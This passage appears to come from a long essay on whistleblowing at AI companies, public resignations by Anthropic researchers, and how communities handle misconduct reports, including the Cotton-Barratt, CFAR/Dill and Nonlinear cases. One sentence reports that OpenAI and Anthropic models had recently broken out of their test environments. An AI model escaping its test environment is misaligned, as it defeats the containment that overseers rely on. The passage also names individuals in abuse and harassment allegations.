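She might also have a securities case. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which obliges them to disclose their risks to investors. If a prospectus concealed a danger that mattered to the company's value, she could report that to the SEC even though the danger itself was lawful. Bullock and Arnold note that the SEC's programme had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers by mid-2025. The SEC would investigate whether investors had been misled, but it could not delay the model.

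### People and pressures the laws miss

AI companies rely on outsiders, some of them unpaid, to test their models. A company can suspend a volunteer's account after an awkward finding and say that they broke its terms of service, which may be true. Tech Policy Press points out that the federal bills cover only people whom a company pays, whereas the SEC has rewarded outsiders for years. Reinstatement to a job and back pay would not help a volunteer, so a useful law would have to restore their access or bar the company from withdrawing it because of a report. Courts would then have to distinguish punishment for a report from ordinary enforcement of the terms.

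The federal bills may also fail to protect employees' equity. They forbid retaliation in general terms, and a court might not decide that this includes cancelling shares or excluding someone from a sale. It might also refuse to award compensation for shares in a private company because their value is speculative. The same article proposes adding one sentence that names the loss of equity as a form of retaliation.

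Under SB 53, a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. In context, this limits the definition of a catastrophe, so a $1 billion fall in the value of shares doesn't qualify as one. It does not appear to stop an employee from claiming lost shares as damages, but the law doesn't explicitly allow such a claim.

The bills also do little for someone who hasn't spoken yet. They would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, who could use this as a defence in court. Unlike the SEC's rule, they would not penalise a company merely for imposing the agreement.

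### Leaks and false alarms

The main argument against broader protection is still the risk to trade secrets. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring just one of the rival's employees. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help people use it. If the tester in the example posted her transcripts to show that the model could attack a water plant, she would also be publishing instructions for the attack.

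Limiting protection to confidential reports to the government addresses most of this objection. LawAI suggests a designated office with experience of handling sensitive technical material, which would also spare insiders from guessing which agency to call. The office would need to be competent and willing to act. If it ignored reports, insiders would have to either stay silent or go to the press without protection. The EU lets people go public if the authority has not acted within a fixed time, which gives the authority a reason to respond.

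The risk of false alarms is a weaker objection to confidential channels than to public disclosure. If the tester is wrong about the water plant, an official spends some days finding out, and the company has to answer questions. A false alarm on social media could damage the company and frighten the public for much longer. Requiring a reasonable belief deters careless reports, while Illinois's good-faith test protects people who are sincere but badly mistaken. The reasonable-belief test is stricter, which is a drawback in AI because experts disagree so widely that a company can usually find one who will call a warning unreasonable.

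Whistleblower laws also place little burden on honest companies. The federal bill would require only that they not retaliate. Bullock and Arnold report that even commentators who usually oppose AI regulation, such as the investor Martin Casado, responded favourably to such proposals.

### Reporting quietly or resigning in public

A private report to a regulator suits a specific danger that someone can check and fix. The insider can share details that would be unlawful or reckless to publish, and can often remain in the job. But the public may never learn of the report, and the insider may never find out whether it achieved anything. An agency with no power over lawful risks may file the report without acting on it.

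Someone who objects to the company's whole direction has nothing of this kind to report. They can resign publicly to put the objection before voters and legislators, and giving up their salary makes it more credible than an anonymous complaint. But they also lose their access to the company, and colleagues who share the concern lose an ally inside. Confidentiality agreements still apply after the person resigns, so they must argue from public facts and general impressions.

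Insiders can both report a concern confidentially and speak publicly if they make the report first. An insider who reports a specific danger in confidence, and later resigns with a public statement that doesn't mention it, keeps legal protection for the report. Posting publicly first alerts the company before any regulator has asked it to preserve its records.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts on X on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. According to Nolan, he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risk but are "locked in a race to get there first". He urged other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions.

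Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, distinguishes Coxon's argument from the claim that the companies' safety work is fake. Coxon thought the work was inadequate under competitive pressure, and he objected to private companies making such a decision alone. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but he feared it would have to: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

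This makes his resignation more an act of dissent than of whistleblowing, although headlines called him a whistleblower. He identified no broken rule or dangerous test, so the laws above would have been of little use to him. He had also already resigned, so he could not be dismissed.

Huamani reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Axios counted over 115 million views of the main post, including repeat views. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) found that the posts drew a broader response from US lawmakers than earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks. According to Izaguirre's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive,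 Dario Amodei, agreed within days that AI development needed to slow down.

Coxon was not solely responsible for this. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, and OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for a slower pace two days before Coxon's posts. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had also recently broken out of their test environments, and Coxon's warning probably spread as it did because the public had just seen this small example of what he feared.

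Support from inside Anthropic also mattered. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making it reliably act as people intend. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were, the more worried they were. Both men were still employed there when they wrote, so people can dissent publicly without resigning, at least in a company whose leaders voice similar fears.

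Anthropic did not immediately respond to Huamani's request for comment. Some sceptics regard such warnings as advertising, because a company that says its product could end the world is implying that the product is powerful. Coxon denied that his posts were a "marketing stunt", and his denial is supported by the fact that he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a senior Democrat on a congressional committee who said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and thought that people who make extreme predictions usually lose their credibility. The same lawmaker nonetheless supported a special committee on AI.

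Legislation was much slower to follow. Dozens of members of Congress called for action in the first three days, but Solender found no sign that Republican leaders considered the matter urgent, and the House had four working days left before the November election.

### From a post to sworn questions

On 5 October, Coxon appeared before all 51 members of the New York City Council, which was considering ten AI bills. He came voluntarily, at the request of the council's speaker, Julie Menin. She had urged AI whistleblowers to testify, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path.

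Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, also reports the claim that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer review it very carefully. An auditor could check this claim. Unlike the prediction of extinction, it gave the council something to ask the companies about.

Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely under subpoena. A subpoena can help a witness who has signed a confidentiality agreement, because a contract generally cannot excuse someone from testimony that the law compels. Turner said he had sent DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures for a deal with the Pentagon, and that Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals.

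At the same hearing, Logan Graham, representing Anthropic, welcomed "smart regulation" and said that state and local governments had a role in it. When Menin asked for the probability of a catastrophe, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know and that even 1% would be unacceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". One of the council's proposals would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law, a financial reward that SB 53 lacks.

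### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma, another Anthropic researcher, had resigned publicly seven months before Coxon but gave readers much less to act on. He led the company's safeguards research team. In a letter to colleagues that he posted on X in February 2026, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, both for himself and within the organisation, to let values govern actions. He also said he hoped to study poetry.

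Many readers took Sharma's letter as a warning about Anthropic, but he did not say which decision had gone against the company's values or what Anthropic should do differently. He may have been protecting confidential information, or explaining a personal choice without intending to accuse anyone. He had no duty to say more. Still, the vagueness was a problem for Anthropic, which could not rebut an unstated accusation, and for readers, who could interpret the letter to fit what they already believed.

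Coxon was bound by confidentiality too, but he named the two companies, described the pressure on each and said what he wanted other researchers to do. This made his claim definite enough for Hubinger to agree with it and for a member of Congress to call it wrong.

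## Receiving and investigating private reports of misconduct

Whistleblower laws do little for someone harassed by another member of the community, because the two often don't share an employer. The accused may work for one organisation, share a house with employees of another and meet the victim at a conference run by a third. Each organisation may hear about only part of the person's behaviour. The community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism tries to fill this gap, and has taken reports about people across the effective altruism movement since 2015.

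### What happens to a report

Wise, Low and Darnell, the team's three community liaisons, describe the process in a guide on the EA Forum. People can give their names or write anonymously, and the liaisons encourage even minor reports because several together may reveal a pattern. A liaison first answers any questions about confidentiality, then listens and discusses possible next steps. The team can give feedback, bar people from events or warn other groups, and it might also suggest contacting an HR department, a lawyer or the police.

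The person who reports misconduct largely decides who else learns about it. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024) lists common requests, such as asking a liaison to hide identifying details even from the rest of the team, letting the accused hear an agreed summary, or asking the team to do nothing unless someone else complains. If the team thinks a further step would prevent harm, it asks the person for permission and accepts a refusal.

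The guide describes two fictionalised cases from the milder end of this work. In one, a man left a conference meeting upset by harsh criticism of his career choice and let the team pass his feedback to the critic. The critic said he had not meant to be so discouraging and sent an apology. In the other, a woman reported comments that she found sexist but probably clueless, and wanted no action unless there were more complaints. None came, so the team did nothing. Over roughly the whole of 2021, the team handled 19 cases of harm between individuals, some of them much more serious.

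The team has little formal power. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism, it advises on admissions to EA Global, the movement's main conference series, but isn't responsible for them. Local groups and other employers can ignore its advice. Some also have their own procedures. EA UK, for instance, names a staff member and a volunteer as contacts and offers the central team as an alternative.

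The team's informal power is much greater, because a private warning from it can make someone lose a job or a grant, and that person may never learn why.

### The limits of confidentiality

The team may use a report against the reporter's wishes if someone is in serious danger. By August 2024, it had done this once. If several people describe the same situation and only some want secrecy, the team may use what the others agreed to share.

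A broader exception concerns Effective Ventures, the pair of British and American charities that house the Centre for Effective Altruism. The team may have to tell Effective Ventures about misconduct at its events, harassment of its staff, or "a potential crime or other serious misconduct" by anyone associated with effective altruism. Read literally, this covers most of the grave reports the team exists to receive. According to the policy, the charities' lawyers very rarely ask for identifying details when the team outlines a case to them. The policy records only one occasion on which Effective Ventures had shared the team's private information for legal reasons, and everyone concerned had consented. The Centre has remained part of Effective Ventures for longer than planned, and was still part of it when the Centre published *Building sustainable momentum*, its report on 2025.

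Someone who is unsure whether the exception applies can find out before revealing anything. An assistant who does not handle cases will check whether a named person works for Effective Ventures, and promises not to pass the name on. The reporter can write from a throwaway address and include a few unrelated names to hide which person they are asking about. They can then ask a caseworker, hypothetically, what the team would have to do if a staff member behaved in a certain way.

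Reporters should also ask in what capacity a contact person is listening. EA UK's undated procedure describes Julia Wise as a licensed social worker, but according to the Centre's policy, she does not act as one in this job. She would have a social worker's duty to report abuse of a child or vulnerable adult only if someone explicitly confided in her as a social worker.

### One receiver or several

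Suppose two people have had bad experiences with the same man, and each tells one of five contact people chosen at random. The second report has a one in five chance of reaching the same person as the first, so 80% of the time neither contact person hears of both incidents. Even with three reports, the chance that at least two reach the same person is only 52%, whereas a single contact person would receive all three.

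Many people never report anything, which makes scattered reports even less useful. If the man harms four people and each has an even chance of reporting him, a single receiver has a 69% chance of hearing from at least two of them. With five receivers who don't share reports, the chance that any one of them hears from at least two is 26%.

One woman's account illustrates the benefit of having one person receive reports. In 2021, aged 21, she attended her first EA Global, in London. At an afterparty, an active member of the community touched her inappropriately and carried on after she said she was uncomfortable. She was too embarrassed to report it, so her partner wrote to Wise, who replied quickly, took steps to protect others and explained her reasoning. Many months later, the woman learned that two other women had reported something similar. She believes the incident could easily have driven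 her out of the movement if nobody had taken it seriously.

She worked for the Centre by the time she published this, which might make her account seem biased, although she later criticised the Centre severely over another matter. A reader replied that people harmed by the team rarely describe their experiences because they fear losing funding, conference places and jobs. She answered that people the team has restricted for good reason will also say it wronged them. Neither point shows how often the team gets a case wrong, and confidentiality makes this very hard for outsiders to estimate.

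Relying on a single receiver also means that one conflict of interest can affect every report. If the only contact person is a close friend of the accused, all reports go to that friend. If the friend is one of five contact people and each reporter chooses at random, the chance that three reports all go to the friend is less than 1%. A sole receiver also accumulates secrets about hundreds of people who may need jobs, grants or invitations, and nobody else knows enough to check how the receiver uses that information.

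Several contact people could still spot many repeat accusations by sharing an index that contains only the names of accused people. When a name appeared twice, the two contacts would ask the people who reported to them for permission to compare notes. The index would be a dangerous list of unproven suspicions, so few people should be able to search it, and entries should expire if no second report arrives.

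### Friends, funders and employers

The Centre's conflict-of-interest rules require staff to hand over a case if they, their partner or a close relative has a close friendship or certain other relationships with the person it concerns. If a complaint is about the leaders of Effective Ventures or someone above the caseworker in the organisation, the team must discuss other ways to handle it with the Centre's leadership or lawyers. People reporting misconduct can also exclude a team member by writing to a different one.

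These rules give less guidance about a contact person who advises funders. In 2021 Wise told a community member by email that funders asked for her impressions of people they were considering. She warned that it was hard to keep complaints brought to the Centre separate from what funders heard. When someone later published the email, she explained that she would never pass on specifics told in confidence, but would probably give a funder a general sense of how well suited she thought the person was. She added that she could not remember ever doing this, and that she needed a clearer policy.

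Her critic objected that a conflict usually makes everyone involved look slightly bad, including the person who reports it. Someone describing a breakdown after harassment might reasonably worry that the listener will later judge whether they should get a grant. Reporting and funding have since become more closely linked in one respect. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program* notes that EA Funds, a grant-maker, became part of the Centre in the summer of 2025. This does not show that reports reach grant evaluators, but staff could rule it out by never assessing anyone who has confided in them. If the team needs to warn a funder about an accused person, a colleague with no role in grants could do so and record the warning and its basis.

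### The Cotton-Barratt case

A case that became public in 2023 shows the danger of letting a friend handle a complaint. Owen Cotton-Barratt was a prominent researcher and a board member of Effective Ventures in Britain. That February, TIME reported that seven women connected to effective altruism had described misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. One said that a leader, whom the magazine did not name, had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview, had her stay in his home and made a sexual remark when she arrived.

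The remaining members of the British board, including Zabel and Beckstead, confirmed that the leader was Cotton-Barratt. The incident had happened more than five years earlier, before he joined the board, and the woman had told Wise about it in 2021. His account differed from the article's in scope and emphasis, but he accepted that he had made significant mistakes.

Wise was a friend of Cotton-Barratt and told the woman so, but the two went ahead because neither could think of a better option. Wise talked to him about power and told several of his colleagues so that they could watch for further problems. Cotton-Barratt apologised, and the woman thanked Wise for her help. Wise's handling of this one complaint closely followed the reporter's wishes.

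It failed as a response to a pattern. In comments under the board's statement, Wise listed four situations that she had learned of separately: the first from a third party, the second from the woman in the TIME article, the third by asking someone on a hunch, and the last from Cotton-Barratt himself. All the information had reached one person, as a central team is meant to ensure, but Wise did not contact the woman in the last case or tell the full boards. When TIME's article appeared, she and Cotton-Barratt agreed that she would work out whether to reveal his identity to others at Effective Ventures. She told the boards, and he resigned on 11 February. She later said she hoped she would have recognised the need to do more even without the article, but might not have.

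The boards hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, which interviewed Cotton-Barratt, Wise, her manager and several women. According to Effective Ventures' *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*, published in early 2024, the boards found that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger, less influential women, some of whom could not easily avoid him. Some of this happened after Wise had told him that such behaviour was inappropriate. In at least one case, he kept making unwanted contact after someone had asked him to stop.

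Cotton-Barratt wrote that the findings gave a broadly accurate impression and that his actions were "wrong and harmful". He was puzzled by the finding about repeated contact. He thought it might concern a woman whose refusal he had regarded as settled, but who, without his realising it, took some of his later messages as continued interest. Readers can't tell whether he was right, because the boards withheld the details to protect the women's anonymity. The boards asked readers to give their conclusions less weight than if the evidence were public.

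The boards banned him from their organisations' activities for two years from his resignation and required training on sexual misconduct before he returned. After the ban, he would need their permission to attend overnight events or join a shared office. They also asked to see any grant application he made to an Effective Ventures project during the ban. Individual projects could still exclude him after the ban ended.

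The boards concluded that the community health team had made important but unintentional mistakes. They found no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise, but nothing had required her to hand over the case or specified when to alert the boards. Her manager had only partial information. The boards considered disciplining members of the team but decided against it.

They told the team to write formal policies on conflicts of interest and on when to involve senior people. Wise described other changes in her reply. The caseworkers now review their cases together every month. In one difficult case, two caseworkers wrote separate assessments and then compared them, which made it harder for one person's first impression to decide the outcome. The team was developing a way to get independent opinions on complaints about powerful people. Effective Ventures began asking the team about prospective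 board members before appointing them.

The ban divided people who knew Cotton-Barratt. One woman described him as socially clumsy rather than predatory, and wrote that his support had helped her escape a manipulative situation with other people. She wanted investigators to weigh his whole effect on the community. Another reader answered that such testimonials could discourage women who had been harmed from speaking up. Two women had commented anonymously on the board's earlier statement that the fierce public reaction made them less willing to report minor incidents, because they wanted to be safe without destroying anyone's life. Their comments are a reason to keep sanctions proportionate and to tell reporters what is likely to happen.

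### A complaint inside the Centre

*CEA's response to sexual harassment* (2026) describes a case in which the team's reforms could not help because the Centre kept the team out. It is by the woman who had praised the team for its help in 2021. In November 2024, one of her colleagues at the Centre sent managers, including the chief executive, a complaint that contained a sexualised description of her rape, which had happened outside work, and speculation about her mental health. Nobody officially told her about the complaint, but one recipient told her informally.

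She contacted the community health team. As she understood it, the team tried to step in, but the Centre told the team that it should not get involved in a personnel matter. This fit the team's published scope, which excludes acting as the Centre's personnel department. But nothing else happened for about nine months, until she complained formally to the legal team.

An outside lawyer concluded that the document was harassment. The Centre's own lawyers had conducted the interviews, and they did not let her see the document before the decision. They proposed that she and the colleague avoid each other in the same office, so she resigned and appealed to the board. A second outside investigator found that the document was sexual harassment under British law, that the Centre had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harassment, and that she should have had access to the document.

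The Centre's chief executive apologised publicly and explained that managers had focused on the colleague's complaint, which they had a duty to keep confidential, and had failed to recognise the harm in what he had written about her. By then the colleague had left and had reached a settlement with the Centre without a confidentiality clause. The usual route for complaints about the community health team ends with the chief executive, so an outside body with authority to take over complaints about the Centre's leaders might have acted months earlier.

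### The panel that cleared Brent Dill

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught reasoning at workshops that drew on the same community as LessWrong. In 2017 it appointed three volunteers, one of them a CFAR employee, to a panel called the Alumni Community Disputes Council. In January 2018, a former partner of Brent Dill told the panel that he had abused her. Dill had attended and helped at CFAR events. In April the panel recommended against banning him, and CFAR's leaders agreed.

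That September, three posts on Medium described allegations against Dill. The panel already knew much of what the first post said, but it had left the allegations out of its report to protect privacy, so CFAR's leaders made their decision without knowing that anyone had alleged abuse. CFAR later compared the report to a "pro-Brent press release" because it repeated his account of himself almost word for word. The leaders thought they should have noticed this even without knowing about the allegations.

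The panel then named the accuser, who had trusted it to be discreet, in an email to people in the community. It also wrongly claimed to have known everything in the three posts. According to CFAR's first statement, the email presented a recommendation on whether to admit Dill to CFAR's events as if it were a verdict on him and on every accusation. CFAR apologised, disbanded the panel and provisionally banned Dill, pending a better process for revisiting the question.

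In a fuller account about six months later, CFAR wrote that it believed Dill had emotionally, physically and sexually abused at least two partners. It rejected the panel's finding because of flaws in the investigation as well as the new posts. CFAR had given the panel too few resources and had not made sure its members learned how to investigate abuse. The panel had no policy on when to contact more of the accused's former partners. Some CFAR staff had been friends with Dill, and nobody had searched his past writings, which might have revealed that other communities had expelled him.

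CFAR also had a warning from its own programmes. In 2017 it let Dill help at a camp for high school students, although many staff already found him manipulative. He invited a student, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. Other staff stepped in. The student had already decided not to go and does not feel harmed. CFAR stopped inviting Dill to youth programmes but let him attend other events, a decision it later regretted.

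Defender of the Basic, a supporter of Dill, disputes CFAR's conclusions in the personal blog *Brent Dill*, calling the story made up and alleging that nobody checked it. CFAR spent months examining its own mistakes, and one person involved estimated that this took hundreds of hours. But CFAR does not say in its account whether anyone independent tested the abuse allegations or heard Dill's reply. The case for keeping him out of events is therefore stronger than the case for treating every allegation as proved. Other critics thought CFAR had been too slow to admit how much it knew, because its first statement did not mention the camp or the friendships.

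LessWrong later banned Dill too. A moderator explained the decision mainly by how he argued, saying that Dill insisted others were oppressing him and pressured them to accommodate him, and that newcomers might not see the trap. A user objected that moderators could use such a vague standard against critics of CFAR and other leading groups. Bans for a style of argument do carry that risk, but this one allowed the forum to avoid deciding what had happened between Dill and his partners.

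### Proof and the right to answer

Courts use different standards of proof because some mistakes cost more than others, and a community can do the same. CFAR called its provisional ban "not a statement of judgment", a sensible way to describe a precaution. Problems arise when people treat the precaution as a finding of guilt, or treat a decision not to ban someone as proof of innocence. A contact person could use a scale like this:

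| Step | Cost if the report is wrong | Reasonable basis |
|---|---|---|
| Private feedback | Embarrassment | One credible report |
| Temporary exclusion from events | Lost contacts and possible rumours | One credible report of serious harm, with a prompt chance to answer |
| Warning to an employer or funder | A lost job or grant | Misconduct more likely than not, after hearing the accused |
| Long ban or published finding | Lasting damage to a career | Clear evidence that an independent investigator has tested |

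Several reports can justify a stronger step than one, but only if they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of a community's 1,000 members have harassed someone. A contact person receives true reports about 6 of them and mistaken or malicious reports about 10 innocent members. The probability that a reported member is guilty is then only about 38%. If a second person with no connection to the first reports the same member, and guilty and innocent members are each as likely to be reported as before, the probability rises to about 95%. If the second person is repeating what the first one told them, it stays at about 38%. An investigator should therefore ask each reporter how they learned what they are reporting and whom they have talked to.

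The accused can often supply information that the reporter could not have known. Describing the team's practice in 2022, Wise wrote that the reporter and the accused usually agreed on the basic facts but disagreed about how to interpret them. Hearing from the accused had sometimes changed her view considerably. But some reporters would not let her approach the accused. In a composite example, three people described a man's intimidating or pushy behaviour, and none would let him learn who had spoken. She kept him out of the Centre's events and told him that she could not explain why.

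A critic who had followed the dispute over Nonlinear objected that courts developed due process in response to injustices, and that a community which punishes people on secret charges will repeat them. Wise answered that breaking a promise of confidentiality might solve one case but would stop people from reporting the next. Both arguments have merit. Which matters more depends on what the community does with the secret report, since keeping someone out of a party on secret evidence is easier to defend than quietly ending their career.

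Investigators can often tell the accused about the allegations without exposing anyone, by giving only the type of behaviour and the rough period and by combining details from several reports. They can also ask the accused for witnesses or messages that would support a different account of the events. Before publishing a finding, they can show the accused a draft, as Effective Ventures did with Cotton-Barratt, although neither he nor the women saw the full report. If even a general description would identify the reporter, the safest course is to take only reversible steps and set a date for reviewing them.

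## Publishing an accusation

A public accusation needs a better reason and more checking than a private report because it is harder to correct. A contact person can usually correct a mistaken warning by calling the few people who heard it. Someone who names a person in a forum post has no list of who read it, and the post may still appear in searches for that person's name years later.

### When to go public

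Publishing makes most sense when private complaints have failed and other people are still at risk. Someone who complained to a board about a manager a year ago has good reason to warn the next applicant if that manager has since hired three more assistants. If the accused owns the organisation or chooses who hears complaints, the accuser doesn't have to complain there first, because that might only give the accused time to prepare. A quarrel between two former colleagues rarely justifies a post if neither now manages anyone, however badly one of them behaved.

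Publication can also help an accused person who is already losing invitations and grants because of rumours.

### Preparing the post

The author should start with records, such as contracts, bank transfers and complete message threads, and look for people who had good experiences as well as bad ones. Sources should approve in writing any detail that might identify them. The author can promise them a warning before publication, but shouldn't promise a date until the checking is finished.

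The accused needs to see the factual allegations in enough detail to answer them, and needs a deadline for replying. Five working days may be enough for a handful of claims, but answering a post about months of someone's life takes longer. The right of reply matters even when the author is careful. If a post makes 40 factual claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, it will contain two errors on average and has only a 13% chance of containing none. The accused may be the only person able to spot the errors.

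Readers should be able to tell whether each claim rests on documents, one person's memory or the author's inference, and how confident the author is in it. Dated corrections should go beside the original sentence, because many readers never look at the comments.

### Two workers in a travelling household

Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded Nonlinear in 2021 to run small effective altruist projects, including a podcast of forum posts, writing prizes and support for new charities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Nonlinear $599,000 in the first half of 2022. The founders moved between rented houses around the world with Spartz's brother Drew, and some staff lived with them. Two of these staff, known in the dispute as Alice and Chloe, left in mid-2022.

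In September 2023, Ben Pace published the women's accounts of working for Nonlinear in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*. Pace works for Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong. Nonlinear gave each woman about $1,000 a month and paid for rent, groceries and travel. The women said the founders advised them not to spend time with "low value people", including their families. They were often unsure which costs Nonlinear would cover, and once spent several days driving around Puerto Rico looking for cheaper medical care before asking whether Nonlinear would pay. Alice had €700 in her bank account when she quit.

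Chloe had taken a job as an assistant. She said the founders strongly encouraged her to run errands by car without a licence, which she did almost daily for one to two months, until she hit a street post. Alice said that when she had covid abroad, nobody in the house would go out for vegan food, so she barely ate for two days. She also said Woods had asked her to bring illegal drugs across a border.

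Both women feared retaliation. Emerson Spartz liked to tell staff and visitors how ruthlessly he had dealt with business opponents. He said he told such stories to toughen up naive young people. After Alice left, Woods sent her messages that Pace read as a veiled threat to her career.

After publication, Chloe wrote in a comment that she had to bargain for ordinary help. When she needed a lift to a medical errand half an hour away, she said, she tried pointing out that a shop there sold Spartz's favourite cereal. She warned readers that her stories were harder to support with written evidence than Pace's.

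### Six months of interviews

Pace began looking into Nonlinear in March 2023, when Woods and Drew Spartz visited an office he managed and two people warned him about them. He drafted a one-paragraph message for the office's chat channel, saying that former staff felt Nonlinear had taken advantage of them and that he could not vouch for the reports. One of the people who had warned him asked him not to post it, for fear of reprisals against the two women.

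*Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation*, which Pace published a week after the main post, puts the work that followed at about 320 hours. He interviewed 10 to 15 people who had dealt with the founders. His colleague Oliver Habryka estimated that Lightcone's staff spent a total of about 1,000 hours on the project. Alice and Chloe gave written consent on 30 August.

Pace said at the top of the post that he had mainly searched for negative information. This was honest, but readers could not easily correct for the bias, because they didn't know what he would have found if he had searched for favourable information too. He believed that a weak post would change nothing and would expose Alice and Chloe to retaliation, so he kept working until he had a strong case. He later acknowledged that this biased the process against Nonlinear. He thought the risk of retaliation justified it, but accepted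 that if the risk was not real, he had made a fairly serious mistake.

He also announced he would pay each woman $5,000 of his own money for her time and courage. Most large American newspapers ban paying sources because it creates a conflict of interest. Disclosing the payments helped readers judge them, but paying only for expenses such as legal advice would have raised fewer doubts.

Pace summed up his conclusions in four claims:

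| Claim | Pace's probability |
|---|---|
| Emerson Spartz uses more vicious and adversarial tactics in conflicts than 99% of people in effective altruism and AI safety | 95% |
| Alice and Chloe depended on their bosses more than employees at any other organisation Pace knew in the field | 85% |
| Both took physical and legal risks they strongly regretted, suffered emotionally, lost money, gained almost nothing professionally and needed months to recover | 90% |
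| Both had credible reason to fear retaliation, far more than at any other organisation in the field | 85% |

Few people who publish accusations state their confidence this openly. But the third claim combines at least five statements. If these were independent, Pace would have needed to be about 98% sure of each to be 90% sure of them all. They are probably related, so he could have been somewhat less sure of each. A separate figure for each statement would have shown readers which ones he doubted most.

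### The request for another week

Pace sent Nonlinear a list of concerns less than a week before his planned publication date, then spoke to Woods and both Spartz brothers for about three hours. They called Alice a "bald-faced liar" and said her false accusations terrified them. Emerson Spartz had called Pace's summary of their answers a "Good summary!", and Pace included it in the post.

They asked for another week to gather evidence, and Pace refused. About 21 hours before publication, they saw a draft, which included accusations that were not on the list. Spencer Greenberg, a respected member of the community who had also obtained a draft, warned Pace that it contained many errors, and Pace corrected some. Two hours before the deadline, Greenberg sent Pace messages that contradicted the story about vegan food. Pace and Habryka decided it was too late to change the post.

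Emerson Spartz had meanwhile threatened to sue Pace and Lightcone for libel if they published the draft unchanged, and to seek "the maximum damages permitted by law".

Habryka gave several reasons for refusing the delay. The sources feared retaliation, and he thought they would be most vulnerable while Nonlinear knew of the accusations but the public did not. Once the post was online, a source who came under pressure could show it to an employer and explain what was happening. Five to ten outside witnesses had also planned around the publication date. Habryka estimated that another week's delay would mean losing about 40 hours of work, because it would be hard to concentrate on anything else. He also regretted keeping quiet about his doubts over FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and did not want to be intimidated again.

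Critics replied that Nonlinear already knew who its accusers were, so waiting another week would give it little new opportunity to retaliate. One suggested letting Nonlinear prepare a reply to publish alongside the post. Habryka answered that Spartz had threatened to sue over the text itself, which a reply would not change.

Pace's argument about the sources' safety has some merit, but he could have reduced the danger to them by publishing the best-supported claims on time and holding back the disputed ones. The 40 hours are a poor reason to deny someone a week when their reputation is at stake.

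### Nonlinear's long reply

On 12 December 2023 Nonlinear published a reply of more than 70,000 words, including an appendix of about 200 pages. It lists the accusations in tables beside messages, contract terms and payment records, so some are easy to check. The blogger Ozy Brennan read the whole document and found that both sides had made mistakes but agreed on the outline of what had happened.

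Brennan found that Woods, the main author, often put quotation marks around her own paraphrases of Pace and Chloe, and that these paraphrases left out important qualifications. Woods also attributed to Chloe a sentence that Pace had written about his own expectations. Brennan thought that Woods could have cut a quarter of the text, which included holiday photographs and a description of her meditation practice.

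More seriously, Nonlinear disclosed Alice's psychiatric history and proposed mental illness as an explanation for the accusations. It argued that readers would otherwise assume that someone who felt so bad must have been mistreated. Brennan considered the disclosure "completely beyond the pale". The disclosure did little to settle the facts, since a bank statement shows when a payment arrived regardless of the recipient's health, and it gives anyone with a history of mental illness a reason not to report an employer.

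### Which claims survived

The evidence that both sides published settles some of Pace's claims and narrows the dispute over others.

| Claim | What emerged later | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear paid each woman $1,000 a month plus living costs | Both sides agree. Nonlinear valued the whole package at about $70,000 a year | Held |
| Chloe drove for Nonlinear without a licence and risked jail | Nonlinear confirms the driving, but Brennan found that she risked only a $50 fine | Held, except for the risk of jail |
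| Woods threatened Alice's career | Nonlinear confirms a warning but calls it self-defence against falsehoods | Warning held, justification disputed |
| The founders discouraged Alice from seeing her family | Nonlinear encouraged regular calls, but its appendix describes advice to postpone a visit | Held in part |
| Alice had to wait for her pay | Nonlinear says it always paid on time, but its screenshots show April's stipend arriving in mid-June | Delay held, blame disputed |
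| Nobody would go out for vegan food when Alice was ill | Messages show offers to cook and fetch food, though Alice denies receiving any burgers | Fell as written |
| Alice and Chloe could not live apart from the founders | Alice spent weeks in other housing. Nonlinear did not dispute refusing to pay for a separate rental | Fell as written |
| Alice was the only person in Nonlinear's incubator | Woods counts five | Fell |

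Pace could have avoided the error about food. Nonlinear concedes in its first rebuttal, reproduced in *When might we see a more detailed response from Nonlinear?*, that he had not seen every screenshot before publishing. But he had seen a first set, in which the founders said they would get Alice food. He did include Nonlinear's denial beneath her account.

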